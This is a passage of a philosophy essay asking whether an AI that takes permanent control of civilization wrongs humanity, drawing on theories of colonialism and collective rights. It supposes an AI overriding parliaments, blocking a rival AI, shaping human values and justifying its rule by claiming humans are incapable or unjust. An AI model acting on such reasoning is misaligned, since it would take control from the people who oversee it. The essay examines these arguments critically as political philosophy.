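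The AI might answer that humans left to themselves would fight a nuclear war or release an engineered disease. Stilz's view leaves some room for this defence, because she ranks minimal justice above affirmation when the two conflict. If a colony's independence would bring a repressive regime to power, foreign rule can be legitimate temporarily. But the ruler must not decide whether its subjects are able to govern themselves. Ideally, an impartial international body would decide that. The ruler must also aim to make them independent as quickly as possible, perhaps by handing over powers in stages. An AI that nobody can overrule and that never intends to leave fails both requirements.

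### If people come to approve of the AI

Affirmation can also grow over time. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later against the wishes of a nationalist movement. Over the following decades, the planters lost their political power and discrimination against Hawaiians diminished. By Stilz's figures, 93 per cent of voters supported statehood in the 1950s. Stilz concludes that just government and wide affirmation had by then superseded any reason to restore independence.

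The associative view is therefore hard to use against AI rule. Sixty years after a takeover, the AI could have kept the peace and ended malaria, its critics could be publishing freely, and most people could be glad it took over. If people sincerely affirm its rule under these conditions, they may have no complaint left, even though they still can't remove the AI.

People ruled by an AI would still have a complaint if the AI had produced their approval of its rule. Stilz holds that affirmation has no moral weight when it comes from fear or indoctrination, so she requires freedom of conscience, speech and association for it to count. Renzo describes how France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who adopted French values and customs, and used abuse and re-education to make people adopt them. The votes of these new citizens could not make the colony self-governing, because France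 had shaped the values behind them. An AI that wrote most of what people read could shape their values more gently, and they might struggle to tell whether it had persuaded them honestly.

Even if an AI manipulates nobody, people may adjust their attitudes to what they cannot change. Philosophers call the resulting attitudes adaptive preferences, and Enoch suggests that people may form them for the wrong kind of reason. An AI's invulnerability is a good reason to stop fighting it, but not a reason to think its rule desirable. The Hawaiian vote has a similar weakness, because the ballot offered only statehood or continued territorial status, not independence. Approval would be better evidence if people could withhold it and get something else, which they never could under AI custody.

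The view also offers another way to resist the hard result. It holds that a state is valuable to its citizens because they create and sustain it together. Even colonial governments needed clerks, soldiers and taxpayers from among their subjects, but an AI with its own power stations and factories would need none of them. People could warmly approve of its rule without being makers of anything beyond their local institutions. Stilz's two conditions don't clearly exclude this kind of approval, but the maker interest she starts from seems to.

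Critics also dispute how much people's actual wishes should count. Blake (2021), in *Unwanted Compatriots*, argues that Stilz is inconsistent because she gives weight to a minority's wish not to share a state with the majority, but almost none to citizens' wish not to share their state with immigrants. In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), Stilz answers that the wishes of people who cooperate politically count because they have a claim against alien rule, which immigrants rarely threaten to impose. This reply fits the AI case well, because an AI with custody of civilization does rule the people it lives among.

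### Deciding together

Enoch distinguishes two things within the value of autonomy. People have non-alienation when their lives fit their own deep commitments, and sovereignty when the decision is up to them. Approval bears differently on each, since contented people under AI custody might have non-alienation without sovereignty. Stilz's account is mainly about non-alienation, whereas Renzo asks whose decision it was.

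On Renzo's "interactional" account, a political community governs itself when its decisions express how its members have acted together. Some philosophers say members do this by forming collective intentions and adjusting their conduct to one another's expectations. Others say members need only feed their views into a suitable procedure, such as a vote, whose result may match no single member's wishes. On both views, a people's decision is its own because it comes only from its members.

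Such decisions deserve respect because individuals have an interest in running their own lives, which includes running some of their affairs jointly with others they value. This is why, in Renzo's example of the couple, even the parent who gets the preferred result has a complaint against the outsider. That parent also wanted the family to make the decision. Stilz similarly says that her own department would feel disrespected if a dean overruled its choice of a new colleague to appoint the candidate Stilz herself had wanted.

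Under AI custody, many people would be in that parent's position. Suppose the AI closes every coal-fired power station within five years. A campaigner who has demanded this since the 1990s gets the closures she wanted, and she may be delighted. But she also wanted her country to choose them, and the AI's decree has made her side's arguments as irrelevant as the coal companies'. If Renzo is right, the AI has wronged her as well as her opponents. The wrong may be small compared with the good the closures do, but the family example doesn't show how large it is.

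### Custody and indirect rule

Elections and parliaments would continue under AI custody, so people might seem to be deciding a great deal together. Colonial powers often left local institutions in place too. Hereditary princes ruled part of the Indian subcontinent under British supremacy. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders so that people would have a form of government they understood. Renzo thinks Cameron's hopes were unrealistic. But even if the scheme had worked perfectly, it would have wronged the Tanganyikans, because Britain would still have had a significant part in decisions that were theirs to make.

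In Miller's reading, Kant describes a defeated state that keeps its constitution and makes its own internal laws while the victor controls its relations with other states. Its citizens lose their political autonomy, though not necessarily their freedom as individuals under the law. Kant held that victors may not impose this status, but left his reasons unclear.

Renzo offers a reason by comparing a colonised people to a person under hypnosis. Someone under hypnosis still deliberates and acts, but another person's will is part of the process, so the resulting choice isn't fully their own. Colonised people likewise go on paying taxes and obeying laws as a community, but they no longer decide alone what the community does. When another state annexes a people and dissolves its institutions, that people is roughly like someone in a coma, who can't act at all.

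A threat is different because it leaves its victim a choice. If a thief threatens your children unless you open a safe, you still choose, though under terrible pressure. Renzo thinks the same is true of a country that gives way to a foreign gunboat. Colonialism in the full sense also requires that the outsiders exercise recognised authority, so that their subjects have no standing to demand an apology or compensation. Rigging a country's elections or blackmailing its ministers is therefore wrong but not colonial.

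AI custody is not exactly like rule by a colonial governor or coercion by gunboat. If parliaments vote to settle Mars and the AI stops the rockets from launching, the parliaments have still made the decision, and the AI has only kept them from carrying it out. If the AI decides how much energy each country receives, it has taken over a decision that people would otherwise have made together. It may never claim legal authority, in which case one element of colonialism is missing. But Renzo also thinks it is wrong to use force to stop a couple from raising their children as they have chosen. Blocking the rockets and setting the energy quotas are therefore both wrong because of people's interest in deciding together, whether or not either counts as colonialism.

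### Who can complain, on Renzo's account

People have this complaint only if they are committed to making decisions together. French citizens without that commitment would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism if someone colonised France, though they would suffer any killing or theft that came with it. Renzo therefore faces a version of Stilz's hard result. If people under a kindly AI gradually stopped caring whether they made the large decisions together, fewer and fewer of them would have this complaint.

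The group must also be reasonably just. It need not be a democracy, since Renzo allows that a people might govern itself through a religious leader it supports. A people keeps its right even if a tyrant has silenced it. A second hypnotist who takes over a victim from the first still wrongs the victim. Similarly, an AI that replaced a dictator and then kept power would wrong the dictator's former subjects.

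Renzo argues in *Revolution and Intervention* that injustice within a country does not by itself justify outside intervention, because the right to self-determination belongs to the people and not to the state. A government that jails and kills its critics may lose its own claim against intervention, and everyone who shares responsibility for its abuses loses a say in whether outsiders should intervene, but the other citizens keep theirs. Most people think Canada could not rightly invade the United States to change its health or criminal justice policies, even if those policies violate the basic rights of many vulnerable Americans. Likewise, the crimes of some humans would not justify an AI in taking control from all of them.

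A people's right to self-determination does not always rule out intervention. If a regime is so brutal that its subjects can no longer act together, restoring their self-determination may itself be a reason for outsiders to intervene, though not to stay in charge afterwards. In less extreme cases, Renzo holds that other considerations can outweigh the right. But outsiders who override it for good reasons may still owe the people an apology or compensation, and they should bear greater burdens to avoid overriding it than they would if no such right existed.

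Renzo holds that both the community and its members are wronged. But the wrong to the community consists entirely in what happens to its members, each of whom has an interest in deciding together with the rest. Unlike theft or assault, this wrong can only be done to someone who belongs to a group. For Renzo's account to support the conclusion that AI custody wrongs humanity, "humanity" must therefore be able to mean human beings who share something they were entitled to decide.

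## Whether the wrong is anything more than other wrongs

Stilz and Renzo think that a people under good foreign rule has lost something that good government cannot replace. Other philosophers explain what was wrong with colonialism without appealing to that loss, or treat it as less important. Some point to unequal terms, contempt or hierarchy. Others think there was no further wrong beyond the killing and exploitation. An AI that ruled well might avoid most of these wrongs, so these explanations are the main challenge to premise 1.

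### Unequal terms

Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some members equal and reciprocal terms. She avoids relying on territorial rights, because colonisers used theories of such rights to justify taking land. Locke, for example, thought people came to own land by working it, which left the hunting grounds of American Indians open to settlers. The wrong Ypi describes is of the same kind as apartheid and the oppression of minorities. It is colonial when one political group does it to another that has its own territory.

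Ypi builds on Kant, who held that anyone may visit a foreign people and propose trade or political ties, but may not impose them. Groups that come into contact should talk as equals and then set up institutions in which both have a say. They can go wrong in how they make the rules or in what the rules contain. The Treaty of Waitangi, which brought New Zealand under the British Crown in 1840, is one of her examples of bad faith. In the English text, Maori chiefs gave up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Maori text they gave up only the government of their land, and the Queen promised to protect their unqualified chieftainship.

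A colonial power might give people a better government than the one it replaces. Ypi compares this to parents who force their daughter to marry a drunken bully, then regret it, end the marriage and force her to marry a richer, more sophisticated man. The daughter may be better off, but she still has no say in whom she marries.

AI custody fails Ypi's test in two ways, because humans neither agree to the AI's rule nor have a say in its largest decisions. But on her account the wrong can end without independence. She thinks France commits no current injustice in Guadeloupe and Martinique, its former Caribbean colonies, because their residents are full citizens with representatives in both houses of the French parliament. A joint parliament of humans and AI systems would not meet her standard if humans lost every vote, because its laws would have to reflect the will of the group the AI had wronged.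 But if humans won about as often as anyone else, they might have no continuing complaint, even though they had never chosen to share a government with machines.

Renzo thinks that Ypi's account covers too much. Most French people, like most Algerians under French rule, never consented to the French state, so Renzo restates the wrong as forced association, which means subjecting people to an authority against their will. This separates the Algerians, most of whom rejected membership of France, from the French, most of whom accept it. But Russia also imposed its authority on Crimea when it annexed it from Ukraine in 2014. Officially, almost 97 per cent of voters wanted to join Russia, but they voted after Russian troops had taken control. Renzo says that no commentator calls the annexation colonial, and concludes that forced association cannot be the distinctive wrong of colonialism.

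Commentators have since described Russia's rule of Crimea as colonial. *De-occupation or (de)colonization?* (2023), an essay on Crimea's future, describes Russia as resuming a settler-colonial project there in 2014 by discriminating against the Crimean Tatars and resettling Russian citizens on the peninsula. Oksamytna's *The Moral and Strategic Clarity of Supporting Ukraine's Self-Defense* also treats Russia's occupation of Ukrainian land, including Crimea, as colonialism.

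Even if Crimea is not a colony, the example shows only that forced association happens outside colonialism. Renzo wants a wrong that distinguishes colonies from annexed provinces. Premise 1 requires only a wrong that remains when the killing and exploitation are gone, even if annexed peoples suffer it too. An argument about AI is stronger if they do, because AI custody is not quite colonization or annexation.

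### Individuals or the group

Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), makes a more serious objection. She asks whether the wrong Ypi describes consists in overriding the will of individuals or of a group, and argues that neither answer works. Her test case is a peaceful Swedish takeover of Canada, in which Sweden governs reasonably justly and Canadians keep their civil liberties, their social services and an equal vote in the enlarged country.

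If the wrong is controlling individuals without their consent, then a police officer wrongs an attacker by stopping an assault, and the governments of Spain and the Netherlands wrong most of their citizens, who never consented to be governed by them. A weaker requirement is that laws should track what each person wants, but democracies fail it whenever a majority outvotes a minority. An even weaker requirement is that people endorse their membership of the state, but by that standard Sweden would commit a colonial wrong against its own citizens if even a few of them were anarchists.

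The wrong might instead be overriding the will of a group, which can have aims of its own, as a state does when it signs a treaty. But then anyone who took over a tyranny would need the tyranny's consent, even if all its victims wanted the takeover. Valentini rejects this implication because she is a normative individualist, who thinks groups matter morally only because they serve the legitimate interests of individuals. The principle could protect only reasonably just groups, but then it would not condemn the takeover of an unjust society, which Ypi also wants to condemn.

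Valentini sees two possible responses, the more radical of which is to accept that Sweden does nothing wrong. Real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so a blanket rule against them is good policy. People who have learned that rule still feel that it applies to Sweden's imaginary takeover of Canada, even though the reasons for the rule are absent. On this view, their feeling that Sweden wrongs Canada is mistaken. Colonial rule still denied individuals equal status, but many governments also deny it to their own people.

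The other reply is to identify an interest of individuals that the takeover damages. Stilz proposes one candidate, the interest in being a maker of one's institutions. Another is an interest in not being treated in ways that count as disrespectful where one lives. Jumping a queue is disrespectful in Britain, and ignoring the governing body's decisions is disrespectful at an Oxford or Cambridge college, because people there accept rules against doing so. A country's constitution is also a set of accepted rules about who decides, so Sweden would disrespect Canadians by breaking Canada's.

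Renzo replies that Valentini offers a false choice, because a takeover wrongs both the group and its members. Van Wietmarschen also argues against this dilemma in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*. Renzo's reply is convincing on this point, but it concedes a good deal to Valentini, because the wrong to the group then consists of wrongs to its members.

The idea of a false positive is harder to dismiss, since nobody has ever seen a peaceful and benevolent annexation. But people react in much the same way to small cases with no history of slaughter. Stilz's department resents the dean's interference, and Renzo's couple resent the outsider's. If the reaction to the Swedish takeover came only from the memory of atrocities, it would be odd to find it in these cases too. Someone could still say that meddling outsiders generally make worse decisions, even in universities, and that people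 have learned this rule as well.

An AI with custody of civilization differs from Sweden in that nobody can vote on what it does, whereas Canadians can vote in Swedish elections. So even on Valentini's radical option, humans could object that they lack equal status, but people ruled by an oligarchy of their own compatriots could object in the same way. On the other option, humans could object that the AI ignores the rules by which they make decisions. If Canada's parliament voted to build a rival AI and the ruling AI stopped it, each Canadian would have grounds to complain of disrespect.

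That complaint depends on Canada being reasonably just. Valentini thinks that many colonised societies probably were not reasonably just, and neither were the societies that colonised them. She also holds that a takeover cannot be wrong in this way if it makes a society more just. North Koreans might therefore have no such complaint against an AI that freed them from their government. An AI could also argue that humanity as a whole is not reasonably just, given its extreme poverty and many dictatorships. If that were right, nobody could make this complaint on behalf of the world, even though Canadians could still make it about Canada.

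### Bad effects and nothing else

Weltman's *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism* (2024) defends a position much like Valentini's radical option. Cosmopolitans think that moral duties don't stop at borders. Critics suspect that this licenses colonialism, because if a government may enforce human rights at home, an outside power could apparently enforce them abroad. Weltman answers that colonialism's effects were so terrible that any cosmopolitan theory condemns it, and that nothing is wrong with it apart from those effects. On this view, called cosmopolitan instrumentalism, if famine drove a group of Afghans to take over part of Colorado, where they set up a peaceful democracy that respected everyone's rights, their new subjects might not have the complaint that colonised peoples have had against empires. There would also be no objection in principle if Canada annexed the United States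 without bloodshed and brought it universal health care.

Weltman argues that Ypi's account offers cosmopolitans no alternative to a right of self-determination. In the example of the two marriages, the wrong is that the parents use force, whether or not the second husband treats his wife as an equal. Similarly, if the United States had made Hawaii a state as soon as it annexed the islands, Hawaiians would have had equal terms, and Ypi could object only to the way they became American. That objection assumes Hawaiians had a right to decide whom to join. Her account therefore rests on a right of self-determination, which she had hoped to avoid. This problem doesn't affect premise 1, which openly appeals to self-determination.

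The more threatening part of the argument is that cosmopolitans should reject such a right, because it puts who should decide ahead of what would be just. A right strong enough to rule out every colony would let a rich country close its borders to poor migrants and refuse to share its wealth with the rest of the world. It would also let groups secede however much that harmed others. Many of the First Nations in Quebec oppose its independence because they expect to do worse outside Canada, but such a right would let Quebec leave anyway.

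These costs largely disappear when the group is humanity. National self-determination is a problem for cosmopolitans because it gives members the power to exclude other people, for example by turning away migrants or refusing to share with poorer neighbours. Humanity has no other people to exclude. Its claim would exclude only AI systems and perhaps animals, which would be a serious cost only if their interests counted for a great deal. A cosmopolitan could therefore reject self-determination for nations and accept it for the species, but would still need a positive reason to accept it, which Weltman's argument does not give.

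Colonised people's own complaints may supply such a reason. Weltman cites the 1930 declaration in which the Indian National Congress demanded complete independence and argued for it largely by listing the damage Britain had done to India. But in the sentence Weltman quotes, the Congress first accuses Britain of having "deprived the Indian people of their freedom" and only then of exploitation and ruin, so it seems to have seen the lost freedom as a grievance in its own right. Margaret Moore, whom Weltman also quotes, says a moral theory should start from the injustice of colonialism, as it should from that of slavery, and not explain it away. Instrumentalists have to say that this conviction is mistaken about the benign cases, which they can do consistently only if they say the same about the dean and the parents.

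Weltman also points out that Stilz's view does not make colonialism wrong in every possible case either, because it allows temporary foreign rule. Premise 1 avoids this difficulty because it is about outsiders who take over permanently.

This view, like the instrumentalism that Stilz rejects, implies that people ruled by a well-behaved AI have nothing to complain about, and that they have a reason to be glad if it rules better than their governments did.

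### Treating people as incapable

Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* that colonialism's fundamental wrong was the "nonautonomy assumption", the belief that colonised adults could not manage their own lives. This belief made it easier for colonisers to exploit people economically and to humiliate them, which Agrawal and Buchanan consider the most serious of colonialism's other wrongs. They agree that losing collective self-determination was also a serious wrong, but think that denying someone's autonomy is more basic than denying a people its political self-management.

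Their account has the advantage of covering wrongs that outlasted the empires. A country can have its own flag and a seat at the United Nations while richer countries still exploit its people and treat them as inferiors. A state can also do this to a group within its borders. Theories that focus on who governs don't easily explain what such countries and groups have in common with colonies.

But Weltman distinguishes a fundamental wrong from a wrong per se, and Ypi, Stilz and Renzo are looking only for a wrong per se, so this is no objection to them. Similarly, greed may motivate most thefts and explain why thieves also lie and threaten people, but a thief who takes your bicycle without greed still wrongs you, because it was yours.

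Weltman also doubts that contempt lay behind all other cases of colonisation. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that the ruler of Algiers had hit the French consul in the face, which would have been less insulting if the French had thought of him as a child. Japan colonised Korea partly to protect its own sovereignty and raise its international standing. Its colonial government treated Koreans as potential Japanese citizens, which annoyed Japanese settlers who thought them barbarians. Weltman claims only that the nonautonomy assumption was missing in the early stages of such cases, so it may still have done much of the harm later. But the cases show that a people can lose its self-government to a ruler who does not look down on it.

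An AI that took control without a low opinion of humans would likewise avoid the fundamental wrong, though it might commit a severe economic injustice by taking so much of the world's energy. A benevolent AI would come closer to the fundamental wrong if it took control because it thought humans could not be trusted with their own future, since it would be making something close to the nonautonomy assumption about the whole species.

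### Hierarchy between groups

In *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, Gadomski keeps the right of self-determination but reinterprets it. Most philosophers treat it as collective autonomy, a group's acting on its own will. They must then explain who belongs to the group and how millions of people who disagree can have one will, an idea that research on how democracies work does little to support. Gadomski asks instead what people were fighting when they demanded self-determination. Adom Getachew's history of anticolonial thought, *Worldmaking after Empire*, suggests that leaders in Africa and the Caribbean were fighting a hierarchy that independence alone would not end, so they also proposed regional federations and sought greater economic power and a more equal voice in international bodies.

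Gadomski therefore treats self-determination as a claim against hierarchy and domination between groups. The right belongs to any group of people who feel another group's power over them and seek to resist it, even if they share no common culture or collective will. Where no group dominates another, the right is dormant until a dominating power appears.

This account fits AI custody better than it fits many human cases because everyone on Earth would be under the same power, even though humanity has little common will. Gadomski also warns that rulers can grant forms of self-rule while keeping people in political and economic subjection, and local freedoms under AI custody could fairly be described this way. But not every powerful AI would violate humanity's right. Gadomski allows countries to exclude migrants on grounds of self-determination only if the migrants pose an oppressive threat.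 By the same reasoning, AI systems that settled distant stars and held no power over humans would not violate the right.

An AI that ruled well is a harder case, because Gadomski leaves the exact meaning of domination open. If having unchecked power over others is enough for domination, as Pettit holds, the AI dominates everyone however kindly it behaves. If domination requires actual oppression, an AI that ruled mildly might not dominate anyone.

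In *Colonialism, Injustice, and Arbitrariness* (2017), Bufacchi criticises Ypi and Valentini for treating colonial violence as incidental. Using the English sugar colonies of the Caribbean as his example, he argues that the violence showed how arbitrary the colonisers' power was, and that this arbitrariness is what makes colonialism distinctively wrong. A slave-owner who could do anything to the people on his plantation had arbitrary power over them even when he did them no violence. An AI that nobody could restrain would also have arbitrary power, although Bufacchi might doubt that such power would stay peaceful for long.

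Gadomski's account also has two difficulties of its own. First, the group consists of people who seek to resist, so contented subjects may drop out of it, and no one would have a claim against an AI that everyone liked. Second, the hierarchies that concerned anticolonial leaders were between human groups. An AI might stop rich countries from dominating poor ones while placing all of them equally beneath itself. Someone in a poor country could reasonably see that as less hierarchy than before, or at least no more.

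### If the AI really does know better

Colonial rulers justified staying by claiming to be more competent than the people they ruled. The claim was false, and much of the anger at colonialism is anger at the lie. A superintelligent AI might make the same claim truthfully. It might design vaccines, prevent recessions and settle border disputes far better than any government, and people might be able to check that it did. If colonial rule was wrong because the rulers were not really more competent, the comparison between colonialism and AI rule would then fail.

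Cosmopolitan instrumentalism condemns colonial rulers for their results, so it does not condemn a ruler whose results are excellent. But a highly competent AI might not produce good results for humans. If it had aims its makers never intended, its skill would help people only while their welfare happened to serve those aims. Nobody could remove such an AI if it began to rule badly, so an instrumentalist can oppose AI custody as a reckless gamble while agreeing that it wrongs nobody if the results are good.

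Agrawal and Buchanan's fundamental wrong depends more directly on the falsehood. Treating competent adults as children demeans them because they are not children. This would be true even if the AI were more capable than they are, just as a man can manage his own bank account even if his sister is much better with money. But competence depends on the task. People who could just about manage a world with nuclear weapons might be unable to manage one in which any laboratory can engineer a plague. If so, the AI would be right to think humans incapable, and it is hard to see how a true and well-founded belief could be the fundamental wrong, though the AI might still humiliate people by how it acted on that belief.

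Valentini's suspicion about false positives also becomes stronger. Nobody has lived under a ruler far wiser than its subjects, so people's reactions to the idea may come entirely from rulers who only pretended to be. Everyday life does provide some evidence, though. A grown man may know that his mother is better than he is at choosing his jobs and girlfriends, but he can still object if she starts choosing them for him.

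The remaining accounts still hold when the ruler is competent, because none of them relied on incompetence. The second husband in Ypi's example may well be the better man, and the outsider who overrides Renzo's couple may know more about children than they do, but the wrong remains in both cases. Valentini's complaint of disrespect also holds, provided the society is reasonably just, since a college's governing body has the last word even when the bursar is cleverer than everyone on it. She treats reasonable justice as a threshold, so a country that meets it does not lose its protection because an AI could do better. On Gadomski's account, superior ability makes the hierarchy steeper. He recalls that Woodrow Wilson praised self-determination while opposing it for peoples he thought unfit. Resolution 1514 rejected unfitness as an excuse for withholding independence.

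A defender of the AI might reply that all these examples involve people of roughly equal ability, and that humans would be more like infants beside a superintelligence. Ypi says it matters less that children never consented to their family's rules, but her reason is that children grow up and eventually run the household, which people under AI custody never would. Differences in ability also don't normally change anyone's political standing. A Nobel laureate in economics gets one vote, the same as neighbours who understand inflation less well than she does.

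Real superiority matters more in an emergency. You have every right to be angry if a skilled driver in the passenger seat grabs the wheel to take a prettier route, but you should thank her if she grabs it to avoid a lorry. An AI that prevented a nuclear war would be more like the second case, and its skill would help justify what it did. But the driver gives the wheel back once the lorry has passed, and her skill doesn't entitle her to drive your car for the rest of your life.

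### Who is left with a complaint

Ypi, Stilz, Renzo and Gadomski all allow that people could suffer a distinct wrong even under an AI that rules well, although Gadomski does so only if unchecked power counts as domination. They differ about what would end this wrong. For Ypi, giving people a truly equal say would be enough. For Stilz, people would have to sincerely affirm the AI's rule, and for Gadomski, the AI would have to give up its power over them.

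Valentini treats the wrong as one done to individuals. On her more generous option, it is still distinct from other wrongs, because it remains when nobody is killed or exploited, and each Canadian suffers it only because there is a Canada whose rules the AI breaks. Renzo is closer to her on this point than his criticism suggests. On her radical option, people can complain only of unequal status, a complaint they could also have against their own government.

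For Agrawal and Buchanan, AI rule involves the fundamental wrong only if the AI falsely regards humans as incapable. Otherwise, the wrong is the loss of collective self-determination, which they consider serious but less basic. Under cosmopolitan instrumentalism, there is no wrong.

Premise 1 is therefore reasonable but not proven. Its opponents have a consistent position. Its supporters rely on a conviction about benign rule that people also hold about families and university departments, where neither atrocities nor false claims of superiority can easily explain it. The argument's conclusion is stronger than premise 1, because it requires the wrong to be more than a sum of wrongs to individuals. On Valentini's account, each individual could have a complaint against the AI without humanity having one.

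## Whether humanity can hold a right as a group

If an AI overrode Canada's parliament, Canadians could complain as individuals, and on some accounts Canada could also complain as a people. Premise 2 is that humanity has the standing that grounds a people's claim. It could be false for either of two reasons. Perhaps no group has rights of its own, Canada included. Or perhaps groups like Canada do have such rights, but humanity, which has no parliament or constitution, is too loose a collection of people to have them.

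### What it takes to have a right

Philosophers disagree about what a right is, and the answer affects which groups can have one. On the choice theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If you owe me £50, I can insist on the money or let you off, and my right is that choice. Only a being that can choose can have such a right, so a newborn baby has none. On the interest theory, a right exists to protect its holder's interests. A baby then has a right to food, because its parents' duty to feed it exists for the baby's sake.

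The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a widely used definition by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: X has a right if X is the kind of being that can have rights and, other things being equal, some part of X's well-being is reason enough to put someone else under a duty. Not every interest creates a right under this definition. My interest in staying alive obliges you not to poison my well, but my interest in winning the lottery doesn't oblige you to buy me a ticket.

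The choice theory restricts which groups can hold rights. The choice theorist Adina Preda argues that the only groups that can hold them are organised ones with procedures for making decisions, because only they can act intentionally as groups. For example, a trade union can release an employer from a promise, but Welsh speakers cannot do this as a body, although each of them may have rights concerning the language. Interest theorists can recognise rights for more groups. One of them, Keith Graham, points out that a group can flourish or suffer injustice without being able to act.

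On the choice theory, humanity is in the same position as Welsh speakers. If an AI asked humanity's permission to mine the asteroid belt, nobody could give or refuse it on humanity's behalf. On the interest theory, a right requires only an interest strong enough to put others under a duty. That interest could belong to humanity as a single entity, or it could be one that human beings share.

### "Its" right or "their" right

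On the corporate conception, a group right belongs to the group as a single entity with its own moral standing. The philosopher Peter French explains which groups could be such entities by distinguishing aggregates from what he calls conglomerates. The people waiting at a bus stop are an aggregate, and any rights they have belong to each of them individually. The Red Cross is a conglomerate. It has offices, rules and a way of making decisions, and it remains the same organisation when its staff change. Any money it owes is a debt of the organisation, not of its current staff.

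*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives an example of how an organised group can come to hold a view of its own. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so each thinks the defendant is not liable. But every point has the support of two judges. If the court votes on the points one at a time and draws the conclusion that follows, it will find the defendant liable, which no judge believes. More generally, a group that wants consistent judgments on connected issues cannot always follow its majority on every issue.

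Humanity has no procedure for turning eight billion people's opinions about Mars into a collective decision, so it is what French calls an aggregate. The United Nations is well organised, but its members are states rather than individual people.

Some groups seem to last through time without formal organisation. People still thought of the Poles as one nation during the 123 years they had no state. Someone could think of humanity this way too, as a single long-lived being that painted the caves at Lascaux and may one day live on Mars. But whether humanity is such a being depends partly on how people choose to see it, so the idea is a weak basis for a right against an AI that sees humanity differently.

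On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and no separate entity holds it. Raz sets three conditions for such a right.

1. An interest of human beings justifies putting somebody under a duty.
2. What the right protects is a public good, and people's interest in that good comes from belonging to the group.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

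The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. Suppose a network of walkways would cost £20 million. The safety of one pedestrian can't oblige the city to spend that much, but the safety of 200,000 might. The pedestrians would then have a right together that none of them has alone, even though they have no leader or common culture and most have never met.

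Raz's second condition suggests that people must already belong to a group before their interests can support a collective right. The encyclopedia entry questions this, because the pedestrians are a group only through the interest they share. The disagreement matters for humanity's claim because it is much easier to show that human beings have a common interest than a common life.

The relevant interest would be the one Stilz and Renzo describe, an interest in helping to decide the shared affairs of one's own group. A nurse in Lyon has some interest in having a say, with everyone else, in where civilization goes. Her interest alone could hardly oblige an AI to leave the solar system open to humans, but eight billion such interests might. Equality is another reason she could not hold the right by herself. If she alone were entitled to have humanity govern itself, everyone else would have to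 take part to satisfy her right, and she would have a right over their lives that they lacked.

The legal theorist Denise Réaume calls a good "participatory" if people can enjoy it only by producing and enjoying it together. Friendship and team games are examples. Clean air is not, because each person breathes it separately. A benevolent AI could give humanity clean air and cheap energy, but not self-government, because self-government consists partly in what people do themselves.

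The collective conception has awkward consequences for defenders of humanity's right. If numbers strengthen a right, as Raz thinks, fifty billion AI systems with interests of their own might have a stronger joint claim than humans to decide what happens in space. Those defenders could reply that the AI systems' interest in governing themselves gives them no claim to govern humans. But the AI systems might well have a claim to share in decisions that affect both groups.

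Another difficulty is that a jointly held right seems to change hands whenever the group's membership changes. About four people are born and two die every second. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that this does little practical harm as long as the members' interests stay much the same. The changing membership may even help explain what is wrong with a long period of AI custody. A girl born eighty years after the takeover has had nothing taken from her, but she becomes one of the joint holders of a right that the AI is still denying them.

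### The case that only individuals have rights

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to attribute rights to groups. Jan Narveson argues that only individuals can literally reason, decide or value anything. Michael Hartney holds that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and that a group is valuable only for what it contributes to those lives. He concludes that groups have no moral rights, since anything worth protecting about a group can be protected through its members' rights.

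List denies that groups have rights in the fullest sense, even though he thinks they can be agents and can deserve blame. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts to achieve them. BP and the French state easily meet this definition. Such groups can have what List calls derivative rights. For example, a university may own buildings and hire staff because letting universities do so makes society better for its members.

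A non-derivative right is one that its holder has because the holder matters for its own sake. In List's view, this requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it, and a company such as BP has no conscious experience. Brains contain dense internal feedback that organisations lack. List allows that a group might conceivably be conscious if it were organised as in the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, in which every person in China plays the part of one neuron, but no government or company resembles that.

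If List is right, humanity would have a right to govern itself only so far as this served human beings, even if it had a working world parliament. An AI could then argue that humanity's right lapses once the AI serves human beings better. The argument fails if human beings have an interest in governing themselves, because nobody can serve that interest by ruling them well. List's view therefore allows humanity a right to govern itself, but only one based on the interests of individual people.

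Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, is less sceptical and argues that groups can have feelings through their members. Suppose a university falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care may still feel humiliated while doing her job and seeing things from the university's point of view. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university, and thinks that it gives the university a right not to be shamed gratuitously and that this right does more than protect the lecturer.

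But Collins doubts that group feelings can support political rights such as free speech or the vote, because human beings have those rights mainly because of their dignity and equal worth. Humanity would also have trouble qualifying for the more modest rights. The lecturer in Collins's example feels the university's humiliation because she has a role in it, but nobody has a role in humanity. The UN Secretary-General might feel humiliated for the UN, but the UN is a different group from humanity.

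These objections weaken the corporate conception much more than the collective one, on which only individual persons have moral standing. A joint right is not just a sum of individual rights, though Hartney might still say it is. Pedestrians' joint right to a £20 million walkway, for example, can't be such a sum, because no pedestrian has an individual right to one.

Other sceptics object that the boundaries of groups are arbitrary. The Kurds, for example, contain smaller groups and live in four larger ones, and recognising a group's right may do as much to create a people as to protect one. This objection mostly does not apply to humanity, because no larger group of humans exists and nobody disputes that a people such as the Peruvians belongs to it.

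### Whether humanity could act together

A right of self-government is a right to do something, unlike pedestrians' right to walkways, which others can build for them. If eight billion people could never make a decision together, an AI that stopped them from doing so would take nothing from them. Political theorists have debated whether there could be a global demos, a world population able to govern itself as one body.

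*Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) separates the question of who belongs to a demos from the question of whether its members could function as one. Some theorists include everyone affected by a decision, while others include only people who share an identity. List and Koenig-Archibugi favour the first criterion, and think it makes all of humanity a candidate demos on global issues. A candidate is a demos if it could be organised democratically to act as a state does, whether or not it already has been. The population of a stable democracy passes this test, and the population of Iraq failed it for a time after the American invasion of 2003.

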